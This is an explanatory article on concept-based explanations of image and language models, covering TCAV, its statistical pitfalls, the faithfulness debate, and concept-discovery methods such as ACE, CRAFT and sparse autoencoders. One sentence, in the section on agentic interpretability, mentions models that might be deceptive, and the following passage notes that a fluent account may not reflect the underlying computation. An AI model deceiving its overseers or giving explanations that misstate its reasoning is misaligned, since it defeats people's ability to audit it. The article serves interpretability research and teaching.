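# User-defined concepts in explanations of AI models: can non-experts define them, and can the results be trusted?

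## How an explanation in terms of concepts is computed

A concept-based explanation describes how much a machine-learning model's output depends on a concept, meaning a property that people can name and recognise, such as stripes in a photograph, the border of a skin lesion, or the tag that a hospital places on its X-rays. In their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues count colours, objects and even ideas as concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). In TCAV, the user defines a concept by supplying examples of it.

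Kim and colleagues wanted a method that requires little or no expertise in machine learning. Such a method would let a dermatologist check whether a skin-cancer model relies on the same signs that dermatologists do, without help from the engineers who built it. The dermatologist is a domain expert, with professional knowledge of the model's task, but counts as a non-expert here because they have no training in machine learning. Whether non-experts can define concepts well, and whether anyone should trust the resulting explanation, depends largely on how the computation uses their examples.

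### Classifiers, layers and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as zebra, cab and cucumber. The class with the highest score is its answer. The classifier receives the picture as a grid of numbers. Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that each number in a greyscale picture typically runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour picture has three such grids, for red, green and blue.

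Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which transform these numbers in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the new numbers on. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled pictures until the correct class usually gets the highest score. The weights then stay fixed, and TCAV analyses the trained model without changing it.

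A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given picture. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 values at each position produces just over 100,000 of them. One can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, so every picture has a location at every layer. Training, rather than a person, determines what each coordinate represents, and a single activation seldom corresponds to anything people would name.

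A gradient lists the rates at which a class score rises or falls as each number in a picture, or each activation in a layer, increases slightly while the others stay fixed. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the example of an animal classifier's "cat score". If a small change to a pixel changes the cat score a lot, the classifier is sensitive to that pixel. Plotting the size of this effect for every pixel gives a saliency map, in which the influential regions appear bright.

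Such a map shows where the influential pixels are, but not which property of them matters. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph that a model classified as a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether the colour of these parts had mattered, or their shape, or both. The maps for other bird species also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body. Viewers have to work out for themselves which property mattered, and can easily get it wrong.

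Kim and colleagues also objected that a saliency map covers only one picture, so a person who wants to know whether ears matter for cats in general must look through many maps and form an impression. Users also cannot ask about concepts of their own, because saliency maps explain predictions only in terms of pixels. TCAV instead returns one number for a whole class, about a concept the user has chosen.

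### From examples to a direction

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes affect a model's zebra score. The user first collects a concept set, a group of pictures that show stripes, such as striped shirts, awnings and wallpaper. The pictures don't have to come from the model's training data, and the model doesn't need a class called "striped". The set can be small. In one case, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough for Kim and colleagues, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) gives an average of about 50 pictures per concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concepts.

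The user also needs a negative set of pictures without the concept, usually a random selection of photographs. The two sets together make up the probe dataset. The software runs every picture in this dataset through the model and records the activations at one chosen layer. It discards the model's answers because this stage uses only each picture's location in the activation space.

Next the software trains a second, much simpler classifier to tell the two groups of points apart. This classifier is linear, meaning its boundary is flat (a line for two activations, a plane for three, and the equivalent in higher dimensions). Training looks for a vector v and a number b such that v · a + b is positive for the activations a of a striped picture and negative for those of a random one. (The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.) The linear classifier is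 used only to analyse the model and plays no part in how the model recognises zebras.

The separation is usually 80 to 95 per cent accurate, according to *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024). Guessing between two groups of equal size would be 50 per cent accurate. Accuracy on pictures held back from training indicates whether the layer encodes the concept at all. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier to separate in later layers.

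The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped side. Scaled to a length of one, it is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Moving a point along the CAV takes it by the shortest route from the region of the random pictures into the region of the striped ones. The simplest of the other methods for finding such a direction subtracts the average activations of the negative set from those of the concept set. Wenkmann and Garreau found this method the most stable for a given amount of computing time.

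### From a direction to a score

A high accuracy shows that the layer holds information about stripes, but not that the zebra score depends on that information. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether the network encodes a concept, which the linear classifier's accuracy shows, and whether the network's prediction uses the concept, which requires gradients to determine.

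Write f(x) for the activations of picture x at the chosen layer, and h for everything the later layers do to turn those activations into the zebra score. The conceptual sensitivity of that score to stripes, for picture x, is the rate at which it changes as the activations move along the CAV:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here ∇h(f(x)) is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations, and S(x) is a directional derivative. If S(x) is positive, a very small step towards stripes raises the zebra score for that picture; if it is negative, the step lowers the score.

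The TCAV score then summarises the class. With X for the set of zebra pictures:

TCAV score = (number of pictures in X with S(x) > 0) / (number of pictures in X)

Suppose there are only two activations and the CAV for stripes is (0.8, 0.6), which has length one because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The example uses five zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Product with the CAV | Positive? |
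|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | yes |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 | no |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | yes |
| 5 | (1, −2) | 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 | no |

Three of the five products are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5, or 0.6. A score near 1 means that a step towards the concept raises the class score for almost every picture. A score near 0 means that it does so for almost none, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. Readers new to the method could easily misread 0.6 as meaning that stripes account for 60 per cent of the decision.

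The score keeps only the sign of each product, so photograph 1, with 2.2, counts as much as photograph 2, with 0.2. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that takes size into account, but they preferred the simple share because it is easy to read. Ignoring size makes the score somewhat unstable. Suppose a different batch of random pictures had tilted the boundary and turned the CAV by about eleven degrees, to roughly (0.90, 0.44). The product for photograph 5 would then be 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, which is just above zero but enough to raise the score from 0.6 to 0.8.

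Wenkmann and Garreau studied this effect in real networks. The variance of the CAV shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random pictures. The TCAV score often does not stabilize as that number grows, because pictures whose sensitivity is close to zero keep switching between positive and negative. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing each picture's yes-or-no vote with a graded one, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half.

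### The significance test

The method will produce a CAV from any set of pictures, even one with nothing in common, so Kim and colleagues added a test. The software keeps the concept set and retrains the CAV against different random negative sets, typically 500 times, producing a TCAV score each time for the same concept, class and layer. A t-test then compares the average score with 0.5, taking into account how widely the scores vary. A concept fails if its scores swing between 0.2 and 0.8. If they stay close to 0.8, it passes, and the user may report it as significantly related to the class.

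With many runs, even a slight difference from 0.5 can be statistically significant. For example, if 500 scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average is about 0.0045, so the average is more than six standard errors above 0.5. A user should therefore look at the size of the score as well as whether it is significant.

A fixed value of 0.5 may also not be the right baseline. Random directions score 0.5 on average, but a single random direction can score very differently. If the gradients of all the zebra photographs pointed the same way, almost any direction would score either 0 or 1. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) found that the t-test in TCAV underestimates how much chance results vary. They proposed a permutation test instead, which repeatedly shuffles the labels that mark which pictures show the concept,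 computes new vectors from the shuffled data, and checks whether the real result stands out from the shuffled ones. Later users of TCAV, including Nicolson and colleagues, also compare a concept's scores with the scores of CAVs built from random pictures.

Passing either test shows that the result is stable or unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't show that the vector represents the concept it is labeled with. All 500 runs use the same concept set, so any peculiarity of that set affects them all. If every picture in a "striped" set shows an animal standing on grass, each run can learn some mixture of stripes, animals and grass, and the scores may still agree closely.

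Nicolson and colleagues created such a case by training a model on artificial images in which only triangles were ever red. The class they examined, "striped triangles", did not depend on colour, and the model correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably did not use redness. Yet the TCAV score for red was high, because the vector labelled "red" also encoded "triangle". This is called entanglement, and the user could not detect it from the score.

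### What the user decides

A TCAV score therefore depends on choices the user makes, some of them without noticing. The most visible choice is which concepts to test. A concept that nobody thinks of gets no score, and the output doesn't show that it is missing. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that TCAV establishes only whether a concept is related to a prediction. A user may find several concepts that are mildly related to the prediction without testing the one that matters most.

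The user then chooses example pictures, which define the concept in this method; the word attached to them is only a label. A person reading the result would accept either thirty photographs of zebra-striped fabric or thirty of barcodes as "stripes", but the two sets may yield different vectors.

The choice of negative examples also matters, because the boundary between the two sets, and therefore the direction at right angles to it, depends on both. Kim and colleagues used this deliberately in relative CAVs, which contrast one concept with a related one, such as brown hair with black hair. A relative CAV can show which of the two concepts influences the model more, but Yeh and colleagues observe that it is less useful for finding out whether either influences the model at all.

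Non-experts have less to guide them in choosing a layer than in any of the other decisions. Nicolson and colleagues tested the concept "cross" in two neighbouring layers of the same model. The linear classifier separated shapes with more than 93 per cent accuracy in both layers, but the score indicated a positive influence on the class in one and a negative influence in the other. They think different layers probably represent different components of a concept, so the two scores would come from different tests even though both are labelled "cross".

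Other, smaller settings include the type of linear classifier, the number of runs and the pictures that represent the class. A program with default values will fill in most of these automatically. Accepting a default layer and a ready-made folder of random photographs is still a choice, and the explanation depends on them just as much as if the user had picked them by hand.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

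*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Much later work relies on this distinction. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the forecast.

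Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people cannot measure faithfulness by judging whether an explanation seems right. Doing so would require knowing how the model works, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. Even useful explanations can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation. This matters for concepts, whose main attraction is that people understand them. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) audited concept explanations and found that faithfulness varied from one concept to the next, which is a reason to check each concept separately rather than trust an explanation because it reads well.

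Perfect faithfulness is unrealistic because an explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, but the degree is hard to measure. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) showed that established tests for explanations that pick out parts of an input can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, a model might rate a restaurant review as negative because it contains the words "awful" and "inedible", either of which would have been enough. The rating then stays negative whether "awful" is the only word kept or the only word deleted. An explanation that names only "awful" therefore does well on a test that keeps the named word and deletes the rest, but badly on one that deletes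 the named word and keeps the rest.

A TCAV score is computed from the model's own gradients, and it is accurate as a statement about one direction at one layer. The conclusion that "the model relies on stripes" is harder to justify. It requires that the vector encode stripes and little else, and that the model's response to a vanishingly small step along the vector reflect how it treats real pictures with and without stripes. Poeta and colleagues regard this gap as the main drawback of every method that applies concepts to an already trained model, because the training never involved those concepts and so nothing guarantees that the model uses them.

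An algorithm can also find concepts by searching the model's activations for recurring patterns, which people then name. Alternatively, engineers can build concepts into the model so that it has to use them to compute its answer. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) takes this second approach because explanations added after training are not always faithful.

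## The case for letting users define the concepts

Kim and colleagues left the model as it was and let the person asking the question supply the concept. They wanted their method, TCAV, to require "little to no ML [machine learning] expertise of user" (accessibility) and to adapt to any concept, including one that nobody had considered during training (customization). They also wanted it to work on a finished model without retraining (plug-in readiness) and to cover a whole class of inputs with a single number (global quantification).

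The argument for user-defined concepts rests on accessibility, customization and plug-in readiness. A class-wide number doesn't add to it, because that number would be just as convenient for concepts that an algorithm had found. Been Kim, the paper's first author and a research scientist at Google, has defended the argument in interviews, talks and later papers.

### Why examples, and why the user's own question

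Kim and colleagues describe explanation as translation between the model's space, whose axes are pixels and activations, and the space of concepts in which people think. Somebody has to specify those concepts. Most people could not define "striped" precisely enough for a computer to apply the definition to photographs, but nearly everyone can pick out the pictures of striped things. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it Kim's own, in which examples worked well for both experts and non-experts. Yeh and colleagues add, drawing on psychology, that people's concepts correspond loosely to groups of similar examples. On this view, users who put together a concept set are grouping similar examples, which they already do.

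Examples also help when users can recognise a concept but cannot describe it, as a photographer may find with a mood. Kim and Lentz (2022), in *Enabling Creative Expression with Concept Activation Vectors*, noted that people have trouble entering subjective concepts, such as a visual tone or a mood, into search tools. However, the concept must be expressible in the kind of data the model takes in. In a 2019 interview for Quanta Magazine, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Kim gave "love" as a concept that is very hard to express in pictures.

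The interviewer also asked what happens when people don't know what to ask. Kim answered that her group was working on automatic discovery, but called the conversation between people and machines "the crux of interpretability". Domain experts in Google's medical projects usually arrived with a list of concepts they cared about. Kim said, "They don't want to be given a set of concepts." One doctor who treated diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, was excited about TCAV because she could use it to test the many hypotheses she already had about the model.

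Kim has a stronger argument than the preference of a few doctors, based on what the explanation is for. She distinguishes the scientific study of neural networks, which may require every detail, from understanding a tool well enough to use it safely, which she compares to reading the safety instructions for a chainsaw. What a person needs to know for safe use depends on the situation. A doctor who diagnoses cancer from cell specimens will want to know whether the model responds to fused glands, a sign that doctors themselves look for. The doctor might also notice that many of the specimens flagged as cancerous have a bluish tint, and ask about "blue". A fixed list of concepts would probably omit that colour because it isn't a sensible diagnostic sign, but a high score for it would reveal a fault. Kim said the purpose was to find out when a system is unsafe. She was wary of the word "trust"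 because people are easily fooled into trusting something.

Users can also choose the terms used to answer their questions. Yeh and colleagues describe a system for explaining a program that plays the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. People label concepts such as "skull on left", and a user can propose a different move and ask why the program did not make it. The answer might be that attacking when the skull is on the left would cost at least 500, while the program's own plan costs 20.

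### Concepts that nobody taught the model

A user can ask about a concept that was absent from the model's training labels. A network trained only to name objects still has to extract information about colour, texture and shape, and it may learn much else that the linear classifier can use. Domino's *Model interpretability with TCAV*, a tutorial based on a talk Kim gave in 2018, quotes the condition from one of her slides: TCAV measures a concept's importance "if and only if your network has learned about it".

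Kim and colleagues tested user-defined concepts on two widely used image classifiers. As expected, red was important for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It was less comfortable to find that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group to "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the networks on categories of gender or race. When users can define concepts, they can test whether gender matters to a model's predictions even if its engineers never thought to include it.

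This is also why plug-in readiness matters. When the interviewer asked why engineers did not make models interpretable from the start, Kim replied that important models were already in use everywhere, many of them at Google. She said "Well, good luck with that" to anyone hoping to persuade their owners to replace them. Many users have less control than Google because they receive a model from someone else and cannot change it.

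Researchers in several fields have since tested concepts from their own professional vocabularies. Yeh and colleagues list the texture of cell nuclei for a model that detects tumours, the eye of the storm for a model that recognises Category 4 cyclones, and certain groups of drugs for a model that predicts acute kidney injury. These examples are good evidence of customization but weaker evidence of accessibility, because research teams did the work.

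### What the original experiments found

The dumbbell experiment is the most direct evidence of how much work a user would have to do. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures for each concept from an image search engine and computed the scores for the class "dumbbell". Arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier result from DeepDream, a technique for generating a picture that strongly activates part of a network. DeepDream had produced a dumbbell with an arm holding it. Almost anyone could find 30 pictures. However, the researchers picked the concepts and the pictures themselves, and they already knew from the DeepDream result that arms were worth testing.

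Kim and colleagues also looked for signs that the vectors matched their labels by using each vector to rank new pictures. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the executives in the example pictures wore suits and ties. When they ranked pictures of neckties using a vector for "model women", pictures of women wearing neckties came first. Anyone can look through such a ranking without knowing how the software produced it, and they suggested that it could reveal biases in the example pictures.

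Another experiment compared TCAV with an answer known, at least roughly, in advance. Kim and colleagues took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. They trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. Each network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both. To find out which, they tested the networks on pictures without captions. The more a network relied on captions, the worse it should do on this test.

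The networks recognised cabs mainly from the object, however reliable the captions had been, and the TCAV score for the object was high. With cucumbers, the networks' reliance on the object varied. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy on the uncaptioned pictures rose, and so did the TCAV score for the object. The scores therefore followed what the networks had learned, which supports the method. But the conditions were favourable, because an object and a printed word are very different visual concepts, and the researchers isolated the captions by scrambling all the other pixels. A dermatologist who wants to ask about the border of a lesion cannot separate it from the rest of the lesion as cleanly.

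### The experiment with 50 people

Kim and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiment used two kinds of saliency map and two of the four networks, one trained with entirely correct captions and the other with entirely random ones. Each participant was given one network and completed six tasks, covering three classes and both kinds of map. In each task, participants saw four pictures with their saliency maps, then rated how important the object and the caption had been to the model on ten-point scales, and how confident they were on a five-point scale.

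Participants using the maps correctly judged which concept was more important 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were about as likely to say they were very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference in importance between the object and the caption or rated the wrong one as more important.

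This is strong evidence that those saliency maps are a poor way to answer that question, but it is not evidence that people understand TCAV. The study compared people's readings of saliency maps with TCAV scores that the researchers had computed. No participant saw a TCAV score, chose a concept, or gathered examples.

Yeh and colleagues, including Kim, later wrote that participants "were almost always able to predict the correct model source" when given TCAV scores, but the original paper describes no such condition. They also wrote that 52 per cent of users were right, whereas the original figure is the percentage of answers that were right. Anyone who read only this later account would conclude that ordinary people had tried concept explanations and done very well with them.

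### The doctor and the retina model

The medical study comes closest to the intended use. It examined a model that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Doctors assign these grades by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues treated these signs as concepts and tested which ones influenced the model's prediction of each grade.

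At level 4, the scores were high for the relevant signs and low for an irrelevant one. At level 1, they did not fully match the doctors' rules. One type of aneurysm finding had a fairly high score, although it points to a higher grade and should not count in favour of level 1. This is consistent with the model often grading level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysm finding less weight at level 1.

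This is how supporters of user-defined concepts hope the method will work. The doctor did not need to know anything about gradients to see that she disagreed with the model, and her objection was specific enough for an engineer to act on. But TCAV gave her no way to correct the model herself, and Kim and colleagues did not report retraining it to see whether that helped. Only one medical expert reviewed the findings, and they do not say that she assembled the example pictures. They designed TCAV to be accessible to non-experts, but their experiments did not test this, and they do not report watching a non-expert define a concept.

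### How a goal became a stated advantage

At its 2019 developer conference, Google illustrated TCAV with the example of a model that had learned to associate being a doctor with being male. The company announced in *At I/O '19* (2019) that it had released the code "so everyone can make their AI systems fairer". The code is free, but users still have to run it.

The claim also appears in Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The chapter *Detecting Concepts*, by Fangzhou Li, lists among the strengths of TCAV that it "does not require users to have machine learning expertise". Li's reason is that users only have to collect data for the concepts that interest them. This claim is stronger than the original wording, "little to no", which allowed for some expertise.

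The rest of the chapter makes the claim hard to accept as it stands. Li recommends more than 50 images in each dataset and more than ten random datasets, and suggests testing several layers. Users should check that the scores meet the assumptions of the t-test, such as normality and equal variances, use a different test if the scores don't, and correct for testing several concepts at once. The official software is a library for the programming language Python. A dermatologist could collect the images, but would probably need a colleague's help with the remaining steps.

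The research project Explainable Intelligent Systems has raised the same doubt. Its summary of TCAV also lists as an advantage that the method requires no expertise, but the disadvantages it lists include that applying the method "is not trivial" and that laypeople without machine-learning skills may be unable to use it. A second objection in the summary is that specifying concepts makes sense only for someone who knows which concepts are relevant to the task. This hardly applies to a dermatologist examining a skin-cancer model, but it would apply to a patient. Neither the summary nor the textbook gives evidence for its view.

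Better software can make this easier. Google's *Mood Board Search* (2022) is a web tool that lets users train a CAV without writing code, by uploading images that share a mood or style and choosing a collection to search. 80 Level's *Google's Mood Board Search Trains a Computer to Recognize Concepts* quotes the aim of letting "people without ML expertise" teach a computer a visual concept as they see it. The tool searches for pictures and does not explain a model's decisions, so it covers only the first half of TCAV, training the CAV. That half is easier to check, because a user who uploads peaceful pictures can see whether the results look peaceful but cannot tell from a TCAV score whether the concept set is faulty.

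### From the user's words to a shared vocabulary

Kim still holds that people and machines should communicate in concepts that make sense to everyone, "regardless of how much they know about ML", as she writes on her website. But in her recent work she gives up the idea that existing human words will be enough. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently. A model's concept of a good answer may overlap with a person's without being the same, and using one word for both hides the difference. They propose new words, some for human concepts that a model should learn and others for machine concepts that people should learn.

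Their method also defines a concept by examples. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Each training example pairs an answer that shows the concept with one that doesn't, much as TCAV contrasts a concept set with a negative set. Nothing else in the model changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when the user leaves out the new word.

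In one demonstration, researchers asked Gemma, a Google language model, to guess a number from 1 to 9. It chose 5 or 7 so often that even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 per cent chance of hitting a randomly chosen target. A new word trained to mean "diverse" made the guesses far more varied. The researchers also trained a word on answers that Gemma had rated highly. When asked for an answer that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote effusive prose, and when asked for the opposite, it refused. These responses give people some idea of what kinds of answers the model rates highly.

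*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more thoroughly. For seven simple concepts, including flattery and brevity, the new words closed on average 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the behaviour in the examples. Each word took 2,100 training examples written by a stronger language model, which is far more than a user supplying 30 pictures. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead worked quite well with the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell far short with the small Gemma model. The ten-example version is more promising for non-experts because it needs no training.

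Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also asked the model what its new words meant. For a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, one of the synonyms it offered was "lack". Although this looked like a mistake, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word had a similar effect on a Gemini model. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. They show that a familiar label may not mean the same thing to a model as it does to a person. But if a model can describe what it learned from a set of examples, the user can check the description for misunderstandings. When the researchers replaced the new words with the model's own longer descriptions, these closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. The descriptions were not always reliable, and the one for a word that made the model overuse "like" closed only 32 per cent.

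Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, go further and propose making the explanation a conversation. The language model would work out what the user knows and where they are confused, then adapt its teaching. They propose this partly because they fear that lay people will otherwise fall furthest behind as models improve. They concede that a conversation may miss important behaviour, and recommend inspecting the model's internals directly for high-stakes uses where a model might be deceptive.

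A conversation is also difficult to repeat. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the result depends on the path the user takes through the conversation, and that a fluent account may not reflect the computation behind the output. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that other people can examine. With TCAV, a second person can run the same test again, using the same concept set, negative set and model, and compare the scores.

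## The case for letting an algorithm find the concepts

TCAV gives no information about a concept that nobody thought to test. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected to user-defined concepts for this reason in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, warning that "humans might fail to choose the right concepts to query". They added that the possible concepts are endless and that a person has to collect examples for each one. Their alternative, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), searches the pictures of a class for recurring patterns and scores each pattern. This approach is called concept discovery.

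Been Kim and James Wexler helped create both TCAV and ACE. ACE replaces only the user's choice of concepts and examples, and uses TCAV for its last step.

When Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They looked through 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. Someone using TCAV would probably have tested the ball and the hoop, and might never have learned that the jerseys mattered.

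### How ACE works

ACE starts with a trained classifier and a group of pictures from one class, 50 in the original experiments. It cuts each picture into segments, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It does this three times, aiming for 15, 50 and then 80 segments, which gives about 7,250 segments for the class. The large segments tend to contain whole objects, and the small ones contain parts or textures.

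Next, the software resizes each segment to the size the classifier expects, runs it through the classifier and records the activations at one layer. It then groups the segments by their activations using k-means, a standard procedure that assigns each segment to the nearest of several cluster centres, moves each centre to the average of its segments' activations, and repeats until little changes. Ghorbani and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that pictures with similar activations in the late layers of such networks also look similar to people.

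Some segments fit poorly in any cluster, so ACE removes those far from their cluster's centre. In Ghorbani and colleagues' example, nearly every picture of a police van includes asphalt, so the asphalt segments form a cluster. If only one picture includes grass, the grass segments are too few to form a cluster and ACE discards them.

Finally, ACE treats each remaining cluster as a concept set and computes its TCAV score. The user receives a ranked list of unnamed clusters, each illustrated by a few segments. For police vans, the top clusters included tyres and the police logo.

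Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To check that the clusters affected the classifier's predictions, they removed the five most important concepts from pictures it had classified correctly, and it then misclassified more than 80 per cent of them. They also scattered segments from a class's top four concepts over a blank background, so that the pieces did not form a whole object. For 20 classes, its predictions were still correct for more than 80 per cent of these collages.

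### How CRAFT works

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) keeps the aim of ACE but changes most of the steps. Fel and colleagues objected that ACE puts each segment in a single cluster, even if the segment shows two things at once. Segments also have irregular shapes, so ACE has to fill the space around them with a fixed value, which can distort the activations.

CRAFT therefore uses rectangular crops, which modern classifiers often see during training. It takes them from pictures the model assigned to the class, rightly or wrongly. Fel and colleagues wanted to explain the model rather than people's labels, and using only correctly classified pictures could hide the model's mistakes.

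The software records the activations of every crop in a table A, with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, whose product comes as close as possible to A:

A ≈ U Wᵀ, where no entry of U or W is negative

Each column of W is a concept, represented as a pattern of activations. Each row of U lists how much of each concept one crop contains. Suppose a layer has three activations and the software has found two concepts, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) then contains two units of the first concept and one of the second, because (4, 2, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). The amounts are never negative, so concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce parts that people recognise.

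CRAFT then ranks the concepts by their influence on the class score. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, passes the altered activations through the rest of the model, and repeats this many times. The influence of concept i is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = (average variance of the score when only concept i's multiplier varies) / (variance of the score when all the multipliers vary)

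A concept that has no effect on the model's output has a Sobol index of 0. Fel and colleagues preferred this measure to the TCAV score because gradients in large networks are noisy, especially far from the output. In their tests, the class score fell faster when they removed concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score.

If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT can split it. It takes the 10 per cent of crops where that concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, where the network may still represent the concept's parts separately. CRAFT also produces heat maps that show where each concept appears in a picture.

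In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. According to CRAFT, the two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow. Few users would have thought to test for ski trousers. CRAFT starts from what the model responds to rather than what people think it should respond to. Fel and colleagues therefore call it a step towards reducing confirmation bias, though they do not claim that it removes the bias.

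### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders do a similar job for language models, and researchers now use them on image classifiers too. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of concepts, using only a few at a time. Its first part computes how strongly each concept is present and, in a common version, sets all but the strongest few to zero. Its second part adds up the directions of the remaining concepts. In a language model, people can interpret a concept by reading the passages that activate it most. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built sparse autoencoders into their image classifier, FaCT, with lists of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and at most 64 active at any position in a picture. All classes share one list, whereas ACE and CRAFT make a new one for each class. The shared list helped explain why FaCT mistook a basketball picture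 for volleyball, by showing that concepts for balls and jerseys raised the scores for both sports. The lists are not perfectly reproducible. Some training runs produced many "dead" concepts that never became active, and others produced concepts active for more than 60 per cent of the data. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared lists trained with different limits on the number of active concepts, the lists scored 0.70 and 0.76 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. They cite a score of 0.5 from another study, in which only the random starting point differed.

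### What people still decide

Someone still has to set the number of segments, the number of clusters and the layer. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of Inception-V3 before choosing a late one. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) used ACE on GoogleNet, another ImageNet classifier, with a different layer and ten clusters per class. Its software let users change all these settings. With CRAFT, someone must choose how many concepts to look for. The factorisation may also have more than one solution, although Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs.

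These choices are less open to bias than the choice of a concept. Asking for 80 segments per picture, for example, does not favour the ball over the jersey. But people can rerun the software with other settings until the list looks sensible, which lets their expectations affect the result.

The settings also exclude some concepts for every user. Blur or dim lighting affects a whole picture, so no single segment isolates it. If a hospital tag appeared in only two of 50 X-rays, ACE would probably discard it, just as it discards the grass beside one police van. A radiologist who suspected that the model relied on the tag could test it with TCAV. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues criticise earlier discovery methods for assuming that a concept belongs to one class or fits into a small patch. Their own list of concepts included shorelines and bathroom tiles.

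In some newer methods, another AI model suggests the concepts. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as fully automatic. It first asks GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, for the visual attributes of each class, such as a golden retriever's floppy ears. A second program then looks for these attributes in the pictures. ConEx keeps those that appear in at least 15 per cent of the class's pictures and meet a 20 per cent threshold for how well they cover the object. Raising both thresholds to 40 per cent left 1,022 concepts for ImageNet, while lowering them to 5 and 10 per cent left 5,835.

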